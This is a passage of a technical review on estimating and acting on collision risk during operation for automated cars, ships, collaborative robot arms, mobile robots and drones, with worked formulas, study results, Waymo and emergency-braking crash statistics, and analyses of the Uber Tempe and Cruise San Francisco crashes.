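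The machine also has to decide when to resume normal operation. If it resumes as soon as the rate drops below the limit, a rate hovering around the limit will make it switch back and forth, and the switching can make it unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a minimum dwell time, which keeps the cautious controller active until the vehicle has settled. A lower threshold for resuming than for stopping would have a similar effect.

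### Tests in which the estimate controls the vehicle

Comparing estimated and observed collision rates shows whether the estimates are accurate. Finding out whether acting on them prevents accidents requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's response changes what happens next.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, ran such a test in the CARLA simulator. A neural network normally drives the car, and a second planner takes over when the risk along the network's planned path exceeds a threshold. This risk is a context-dependent score set by prioritised rules, not a collision rate. For example, another vehicle counts as medium risk by default and low risk if it is behind the car, but an emergency vehicle always counts as high risk. Another rule takes away the car's right of way when an ambulance is about to reach the junction.

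In all 160 scenarios, a car or an ambulance ran a red light at a junction. The automated car hit it 48 times when the neural network drove alone and 5 times with the risk check. But with the check, the automated car also ran into trees or fences in 7 scenarios, which never happened without it. In these 7, the second planner steered away from the other vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could make. Total crashes therefore fell from 48 to 12, or by 75 per cent.

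A newer neural network without any risk check had 8 collisions with the other vehicle and none with trees or fences. Better training therefore achieved at least as much as the check in these scenarios. Janssen and colleagues did not test whether the check would also improve the newer network, or measure how often the check intervenes needlessly in ordinary traffic. The system ran slower than real time, and the simulator supplied information that a real car would have to detect, such as the speeds of other vehicles and whether a vehicle was an ambulance.

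*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a car that does not switch controllers at the first sign of danger, because it would then switch too often. At each control step, the software checks whether the car is keeping a sufficient margin from a pedestrian. A risk budget sets how many of the most recent steps may fall short before a more cautious controller takes over. This controller considers many possible positions for the car and the pedestrian and limits the average of the worst outcomes.

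Chang and colleagues proved that a car can still end a series of steps safely after a few bad ones if the good steps make up for them. Suppose each step's effect on the safety margin fades by 10 per cent with every later step, and the budget allows 2 bad steps in any 10. Each bad step may then fall short by up to about 2.4 times the margin that a good step provides, and the car will still be at a safe distance after ten steps. The proof assumes that the car starts from a safe position and that a safe manoeuvre exists.

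In the hardest simulated case, the pedestrian's position was uncertain by 5 metres. Between 94 and 96 per cent of 300 trials ended without a collision, so the car hit 12 to 18 pedestrians. With errors that large, it may have located the pedestrian too late for any safe manoeuvre. The result shows that the car can recover from short lapses, but this collision rate would be unacceptable on a road.

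*Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (Kaya, Gezer and colleagues, 2026) examines the trade-off between route length and risk for ships. In simulation, a planner searched for routes past fixed and moving obstacles, minimising a weighted sum of the route's length and the probability of collision or grounding along it. The table gives the averages over 50 trials for each weight.

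| Weight on distance | Route length | Probability of collision or grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 |

Reducing the weight on distance from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the route 8 per cent longer and cuts the probability by about three quarters. Reducing it to zero adds another 20 per cent to the length. These figures are averages, and even with a weight of 0.3, the most dangerous of the 50 routes had a probability of about 0.5.

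A weighted sum allows this because a much shorter route can make up for a high risk. The same group's next planner, described in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds a hard limit. It calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 at several points along each possible leg of the route and rejects the leg if any score exceeds 0.15. A leg with a short dangerous stretch can therefore be rejected even if its average risk is low. The score comes from a Bayesian network, structured much like a bow-tie diagram, that accounts for water depth, traffic, the environment and how close other vessels will come.

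In a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway, the planner continuously updated the ship's route as another vessel moved through the area. One risk calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, and the ship takes 16.7 seconds to cover a 50-metre step at 3 m/s, so the planner can make about 88,000 calculations before the ship needs a new plan.

How strict the limit of 0.15 is depends on how the score weights severity. A catastrophic outcome, such as a death or the loss of the ship, counts as 1, and a critical one, such as a hull breach or serious injuries, as 0.25. A leg with a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe would just pass, as would one with a 60 per cent chance of a critical accident. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate them to accident data, so the probabilities can be used to rank routes but not as accident frequencies. The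 planner also ignores the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so it may pass another ship on the forbidden side, where that ship's crew would not expect it.

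## Robots near people: separation limits and workplace trials

A factory robot arm repeats known movements near a few people, so engineers can measure how quickly it stops instead of estimating how often it crashes. Safety standards offer two main ways to protect people who share its workspace while it moves. The robot can stop before a person reaches it, or move gently enough that contact does no serious harm.

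### The protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance becomes too short. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common layout with three areas. The robot works at full speed while the person is in the outermost area, slows when the person enters the middle one and stops when the person enters the innermost one. Engineers calculate the stopping boundary as follows:

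S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. The sensors and controller take time t_r to react, and the robot then takes time t_s to stop, travelling a distance b as it brakes. The margin m covers errors in the measured positions and the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

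Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling 0.2 metres while it brakes. The margins add 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking. The protective distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

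This resembles the RSS safe distance for cars, except that it allows for the person to keep walking until the robot has stopped. Better brakes therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. If the robot stopped in 0.2 seconds over 0.1 metres, the distance would fall to 0.88 metres, and three quarters of the reduction would come from the person walking less far.

According to the sensor survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), engineers must assume a person moves at 1.6 m/s when nothing monitors the person's speed. In its example, a robot moving at 5 m/s reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres, which gives a required separation of 0.24 metres before sensor margins. This looks too low, because a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the separation to about 0.44 metres.

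### Limiting the force of contact

Separation monitoring stops the robot whenever someone comes close, even if that person needs to hand it a part. The alternative, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. The limits are stricter when a body part is clamped against something such as a table than when it takes a brief blow and can recoil, because the clamping force persists.

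A simple model of a blow treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If F is the highest permitted force and μ the reduced mass of the two colliding bodies (their masses multiplied together, then divided by their sum), the highest permitted speed is:

v = F / √(kμ)

If the force limit is 280 newtons and the moving part of the robot has a mass of 10 kg, the robot can move at up to about 1.4 m/s near a free hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. Near a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, it can move at up to about 0.6 m/s. The chest is softer, but the robot must move more slowly near it because the light hand is easily pushed aside. Pressure needs its own limit because a screwdriver concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a rounded gripper.

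Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *PRO-MIND*, point out that force limiting ignores distance, so the robot stays slow even when nobody is near. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) combines force limits with a protective distance. When a person comes within that distance, the robot slows to a speed set by the force limits. The method also measures distances between individual points on the robot and the person's body, which restricts the robot less than a single stop zone around its base.

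### A specification becomes part of a standard

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, gives detailed rules for both methods. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the documents and finds that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbs most of the specification. The distance formula is now in a binding annex. The pressure and force limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, but the binding text refers to them and requires companies that install robots to measure contact forces. ISO (2025) still presents ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard.

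The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot". Whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on its tool, workpiece, program and the room, as well as the arm. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards body, lists a new test for the maximum force of robots in Class I, one of two classes the revision introduces. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise costs, which may discourage companies from letting people work beside robots where they don't have to.

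### Fixed zones and live zones

An engineer who sets a fixed zone must use the robot's highest speed and longest stopping time. A controller that recalculates the distance during operation can use the robot's present speed. For the robot in the example, which brakes at 2.5 m/s², the distances are:

| Robot's speed towards the person | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.30 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.03 m |
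| 0.5 m/s | 0.78 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.56 m |
| Almost 0 | 0.36 m |

With a fixed zone, the robot stops when the person is 1.3 metres away, but with a live calculation it can still work at half speed at 0.78 metres.

Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, compared three controllers with 27 volunteers, who repeatedly walked along set paths into the workspace of a seven-jointed arm while it worked. The first controller used fixed zones and always applied the worst-case stopping time. The second tried a list of stopping times and chose the shortest that the arm could achieve from its current motion. The third continuously calculated the shortest possible stopping time and counted only the part of the arm's braking movement along the line to the person.

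Total task time was 53.0 per cent shorter with the list and 60.7 per cent shorter with the continuous calculation than with fixed zones. All three controllers assumed that people move at 1.6 m/s, so the gains came entirely from better knowledge of the robot. The gains are small for a robot that people rarely approach.

Safety zones that are updated during operation still slow production somewhat. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the controller surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere that grows as the robot speeds up, and recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11 per cent longer than it would have with no safety interventions, a smaller delay than with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance.

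Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2019), in *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing*, showed people the boundary of a robot's current zone, either projected on the work surface or through an augmented-reality headset. Twenty inexperienced students assembled part of a diesel engine with the robot, which carried the heavier pieces, including a 4.3 kg shaft. A depth camera watched a strip around the zone and stopped the robot if anything entered that strip. In the comparison condition, the students had to stay 4 metres away whenever the robot moved.

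The displays reduced assembly time by 21 to 24 per cent and the robot's idle time by 57 to 64 per cent. Most of these reductions probably came from letting people and the robot work at the same time, since they never shared the workspace without a display. The students' ratings favoured the projector, and Hietanen and colleagues concluded that the headset was not yet ready for factories.

### Results from working factories

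Gains in production have been smaller. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, installed a camera in two robot cells at two companies. Over several shifts, software recorded where people walked and whether they were working at the cell or passing by. It then replayed these movements against several zone sizes and counted how often each would have stopped the robot.

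Fewer passers-by enter a smaller zone, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder to stop in time. The software weighs the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower movement. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the robot in the worked example, the same change would lower the permitted speed from about 1.37 to 1.12 m/s, so it would save time only if it prevented enough stops.

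Output rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues could not publish the full data for confidentiality reasons and do not report a comparison cell without the change, so other causes may account for part of the increase. The result is still useful because it comes from ordinary production, where views were obstructed and people were not following a script.

The new zones also stayed fixed during operation. Every configuration has to pass an acceptance test before use, so a safety engineer reviewed the recommendation and changed the zone once. Even for this single change, the researchers found no companies beyond the two that took part, partly because of data protection and partly because changing an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment. They cite a survey of German robot installers in which 75 per cent said that safety standards limit performance,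 but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a running cell with new data.

### How people respond

In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to build Lego models beside a robot arm. In one condition, the arm kept a constant speed. In the other, it slowed to 80, 50 or 30 per cent of that speed as the person came closer, and steered around them at very short range. Participants reported a lower workload with the adaptive arm (8.4 against 9.7 on a standard questionnaire), and 15 of the 16 preferred it. Three of those 15 said they would probably choose the constant arm if they had a high production target.

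The adaptive arm averaged 67 per cent of full speed, which could reduce output by up to a third. Participants did not experience this loss, because the arm collected the finished model after 35 seconds in both conditions. They had also heard beforehand how the adaptive arm worked, which may have affected their answers.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting. They had 48 people sort small parts while an arm moved cubes past them, always keeping the protective distance. In some sessions the arm slowed or stopped on a fixed path, and in others it continuously planned a new path around the person. Each participant tried both versions, with and without extra slowing when their heart rate rose.

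| Behaviour of the arm | Average time per cube |
|---|---|
| Fixed path | 20.0 s |
| Fixed path, slower when heart rate rises | 22.6 s |
| Replanned path | 11.8 s |
| Replanned path, slower when heart rate rises | 13.5 s |

Replanning cut the time by about 40 per cent, but people ranked the fixed path as safer, probably because the arm moved more slowly and predictably on it. Their heart rates and nervousness ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Replanning would help less where people block the path only briefly, since waiting can be quicker than a detour.

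Slowing in response to heart rate made the arm less productive without making people feel safer. On the fixed path, they felt slightly less safe, perhaps because the arm stopped more often. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that people already felt safe with a light arm that kept its distance. This fits the results of Hostettler and colleagues, whose comparison arm did not respond to people at all. Slowing near people seems to help, but further slowing may add little.

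### Mobile robots and drones

The 2025 revision excludes robots mounted on driverless trucks or other mobile platforms, as well as service robots for the public. Schneider and colleagues note that new European machinery legislation will cover autonomous mobile machines. The same formula applies to these robots in principle, but the distances it gives are hard to keep in a corridor. For example, a delivery robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², with margins of 0.2 metres, needs a protective distance of about 4.3 metres from a person walking towards it. At 0.5 m/s, it needs about 1.5 metres.

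If the robot only has to avoid people who stand still, 1.6 metres is enough even at 1.5 m/s, but someone walking towards it could then reach it before it stops. That person would have to step aside, so it helps if people can see where the robot is going. Hietanen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chadalavada and colleagues in which a mobile robot projected its planned path onto the floor. Participants found its movements more predictable, but this does not show that they had fewer collisions or near misses.

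Mobile robots also lose track of people behind shelves and corners. A cautious controller can allow for the person having walked in any direction since the last detection. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the area to avoid has a radius of 4.8 metres after three seconds, so the robot soon has to slow down or wait until it detects the person again.

A drone can injure people on the ground whom its sensors never detect. Engineers estimate this ground risk by multiplying the crash rate per flight hour by the area a falling drone would hit, the population density and the probability that a person it hits dies. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours, hits an area of 2 square metres and kills half the people it strikes. Over a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, it would cause on average one death per 2 million flight hours.

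If a motor then overheats and the expected crash rate rises to one in 100 hours, the risk becomes one death in 20,000 flight hours. Flying along a river with 50 people per square kilometre would return the risk to its earlier value, so a drone that updates its expected crash rate and the population density below it during flight can switch to a safer route or landing place. This works only if the drone detects the fault, and Giacomossi and colleagues' calculation for drone swarms allowed few missed faults. Testing such estimates by flying faulty drones over crowds would be irresponsible, so the evidence has to come from simulation, component tests and accident records.

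### What certified sensors can detect

Live zones around robot arms depend on sensors that locate people reliably, but the sensors that meet safety standards detect little. The cells studied by Bajrami and colleagues use a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane. It can detect legs but not an arm reaching above the plane, so engineers have to add a margin for reach. *Safe physical HRI* reported in 2019 that industry still needed safety-rated devices that give three-dimensional positions, and that an obstructed view could make its own system misjudge a person's distance.

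The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Tusseyeva and colleagues located people to within 4 millimetres, but they used 12 motion-capture cameras and a suit covered in markers, which few factories would accept.

One solution is to keep the uncertified sensor out of the safety system. An error in Bajrami and colleagues' camera could lead to a poor recommendation, but the certified scanner would still stop the robot. An uncertified camera could also slow the robot below the scanner's speed limit, which could make people more comfortable. It could not deliver the time savings that Scalera and colleagues measured, because those depend on using the live measurement to allow movement that a fixed zone would forbid. A measurement used this way has to meet the safety standard itself.

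### People who move faster than assumed

No standard can prevent a person from running or falling towards a robot. Studies also assume different human speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, while Tusseyeva and colleagues use 2 m/s for seated people. Using 1.6 m/s in the first system would add 18 centimetres to its protective distance.

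That system pushes the arm away from an approaching hand as if a spring connected them. Even with the lower assumed speed, the arm spent part of each trial inside the protective distance. Adding a damper, which pushes back harder against a fast hand, reduced the time spent inside it. Such a robot may avoid contact in practice, but it doesn't satisfy the rule at all times.

Even when the assumption is broken, the robot may slow down before impact. In the worked example, if the position measurements are exact, someone running at 3 m/s from 1.3 metres away would reach the robot after about 0.34 seconds, when it has slowed from 1 to about 0.4 m/s. This is below the 0.6 m/s permitted for the chest in the force example, which is a good reason to use force limits as a backup. But the runner would still hit the arm at 3 m/s, and neither method can prevent that.

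Lagomarsino and colleagues instead adapt the separation distance to the worker's attention and mental effort, which their software estimates from camera images. The zone grows when the worker is distracted. This is sensible if the estimate can only add to a fixed minimum distance. If it could also shrink the zone below that minimum, software that mistook a distracted worker for an attentive one could leave them with too little protection.

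### Machines that cannot simply stop

The formula assumes that a stopped robot is safe. An arm bolted to the floor can engage its brakes and stay still, but a two-legged robot needs power to remain upright and a drone needs power to hover. If an emergency stop cuts the power, either may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

The stopping time of a two-legged robot must include the time it takes to reach a stable position. If the robot needs 2 seconds to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. A robot 1.6 metres tall could also fall 1.6 metres in any direction, so the protective distance would be 4.8 metres before margins.

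Engineers can shorten the separation distance a balancing robot needs by stopping its arms and forward movement at once while its legs continue to balance. This resembles the monitored standstill in the revised ISO 10218, in which a safety system checks that a robot stays still, except that a balancing robot must keep making small movements. Engineers can also give the balance system its own power supply. Both solutions make the balance controller part of the safety system, so engineers would have to show that it is as reliable as the brakes on an ordinary arm.

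## Vehicles in service: crash statistics and crash investigations

Automated cars on public roads meet unplanned situations that simulations and workplace trials do not cover. They have now driven far enough for researchers to compare how often they crash. After a crash, investigators can often use the vehicle's recordings to reconstruct what its software calculated in the seconds before impact.

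### When automatic emergency braking triggers

Automatic emergency braking is the most widely deployed form of collision-risk estimation during operation. A radar, a camera or both measure the distance and closing speed to the object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision or a similar measure. The system usually warns the driver first. If the driver neither brakes nor steers away, the system applies the brakes.

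To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the system must start braking while the gap is at least the braking distance, v²/2a. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so this is the lowest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash. For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s², this minimum is 1.25 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 2.5 seconds.

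A system that always triggered 1.25 seconds before impact would therefore stop in time from 20 m/s on the dry road but only from 10 m/s on the wet one. Engineers could make it trigger at 2.5 seconds, but many drivers are still about to brake or steer around the obstacle at that point, so the car would often brake unnecessarily.

According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system that Volvo fitted to its 2017 XC90 can prevent a collision with another vehicle at closing speeds of up to 31 mph (14 m/s). Above that speed, it can only make the impact less severe.

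### Effect on rear-end and pedestrian crashes

PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), one of the largest studies of these systems. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched these records with police crash reports from 16 states.

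The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they compared two kinds of rear-end crash. Emergency braking should make a car less likely to run into another car, but should have little effect on how often other cars run into it. The number of times cars were struck from behind can therefore stand in for how much they were on the road. If S is the number of cars that struck another from behind and C the number that were struck, the reduction is:

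1 − (S / C with the system) / (S / C without it)

For example, if cars without the system struck others 1,200 times for every 1,000 times they were struck, and cars with it struck others 600 times, the reduction would be 50 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. The table gives the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

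| Severity of crash | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes (for pedestrians, all with a possible injury or worse) | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

The reduction in rear-end crashes grew from 45.5 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 per cent for 2021–2023. It was smaller in bad weather and on poor road surfaces, as expected given the longer braking distances. PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may explain the smaller reduction in the most serious crashes.

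The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller. One probable reason is how quickly a pedestrian can enter the car's path. Someone who steps off the kerb 1 metre from the path at 1.6 m/s reaches it in about 0.6 seconds. To stop in time, a car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 0.84 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian, so the system would have to brake before the pedestrian reached the path. The comparison group may also suit pedestrian crashes less well, because a car that often gets hit from behind does not necessarily pass many pedestrians.

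PARTS knew whether each car was built with the system but not whether the driver had switched it off, so the estimates are probably too low. All cars with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the result is the combined effect of both. Even so, this is unusually good evidence for online risk estimation, because the cars with and without the system were otherwise similar and had human drivers.

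### False braking

CarExpert, an Australian motoring website, mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no figures. Police reports are little help here because a car that brakes for no reason usually does not crash.

False braking has to be very rare to be tolerable, because the crashes that the system prevents are rare. Suppose a driver would run into the car ahead once in 40 years, and the system halves this rate, preventing one crash every 80 years. If it also brakes needlessly once every 4 years, the driver will experience 20 false activations for each crash prevented.

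A needless stop can also cause a crash if the driver behind reacts too late, and such crashes would distort the PARTS comparison. If emergency braking made cars 10 per cent more likely to be struck from behind, a true reduction of 44 per cent in striking crashes would appear as 49.1 per cent. PARTS (2025) checked for this in a separate analysis using mileage data and found that cars with emergency braking were struck from behind no more often than other cars. This is evidence that false braking does not cause many police-reported rear-end crashes overall, though particular models could still have a problem, and the analysis does not count false activations that end harmlessly.

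### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo publishes the largest set of results for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

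| Outcome of crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes (88 against 169), probably because an automated car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

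The benchmark excludes motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also increased the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had used similar methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

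The benchmark still does not account for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars. Little of the gap comes from Waymo's cars being newer. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

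These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver would on the same streets. They do not show how much of the reduction comes from estimating risk while driving, because a driverless taxi also has sensors on all sides, keeps to the speed limit and never gets tired or drunk. It can also request help from a remote person when its software cannot resolve an unusual situation.

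To measure the contribution of the risk estimate, a company would have to compare cars that differed only in that component, but Waymo combines the results of all its software versions. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent reduction in injury crashes, at the usual level of significance, would require about 2.2 billion miles of driving per version, eight times as far as the whole fleet has driven. If the component halved injury crashes, about 70 million miles per version would be enough.

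Crash statistics measure an effect without identifying its cause. Crash investigations can trace which calculation went wrong, but a single crash gives almost no information about how often the same error occurs. Uber's test fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times before its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, at a point with no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarises the case, and the full NTSB report reconstructs what the software calculated. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

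| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
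| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Even a constant-speed prediction needs at least two positions of the same object, so the software usually treated the woman as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

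The software detected her but kept changing its classification. The decisive failure was in predicting her path, because the software discarded the measurements that would have shown her moving across the road. Because it predicted no conflict, it rated the situation as safe until 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point the software recognised the emergency, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they had programmed a one-second delay whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

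After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely within its limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph even with braking from the first moment of the emergency. The limits made the ride smoother and false alarms less harmful, but they left the software almost unable to respond to a real emergency that it recognised late.

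The operator was the main safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for rarely checking whether its operators were paying attention and for reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

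A real system might have done worse than the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at almost 44 mph, and Volvo's system was designed to protect pedestrians only up to 43 mph. But the simulation shows that a simple, independent check could have helped where the more complicated system failed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the impact. The company also put a second operator back in each car and monitored the operators' attention. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. At that distance, braking at about 2.5 m/s², little more than an ordinary stop, would have been enough to avoid the crash. Uber made this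 assessment of its own software already knowing the outcome, so it does not show how often the new software would brake needlessly or fail to brake for someone else.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, in the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version has large redactions, but it gives a detailed sequence of events.

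The taxi's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. However, it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's own path, not what would happen if they hit each other, so the taxi continued at about 18 mph.

The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and by then the software was tracking her only intermittently. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, which reduced its speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

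Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is more plausible for a human driver, who may need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, than for a computer. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to respond after the Nissan hit her. A rule to brake whenever someone is hit in the next lane would have been enough, and it would rarely cause a false alarm, because such collisions are rare.

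After the collision, the taxi's software used the position of the tracked object just before contact to estimate where on the vehicle the impact had occurred. The woman was lying on the ground with only her raised leg visible to the relevant lidar sensors, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but its instructions for a side impact were to move to the outermost lane and stop out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 6 metres.

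The woman's body was interfering with the wheels, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. A fault monitor eventually treated this as a fault in the vehicle and ordered an immediate stop. A side camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

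All three tasks of dynamic risk assessment failed in this crash. Projection failed first, because the planner did not consider the consequences of a collision in the next lane. Observation failed when the software lost track of the woman. Rating failed when the software classed a frontal impact as a less serious side impact and chose the wrong response, which led to the dragging.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It is much more dangerous after hitting a person, who may be under the car. Suppose that a stationary taxi has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash before help arrives, and that driving off with someone underneath would almost certainly cause serious injury. Pulling over would be safer only if the probability that someone is underneath were below about 1 in 1,000. A single estimate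 of the impact's location, based on a partly hidden leg, could not justify that much confidence that nobody is there.

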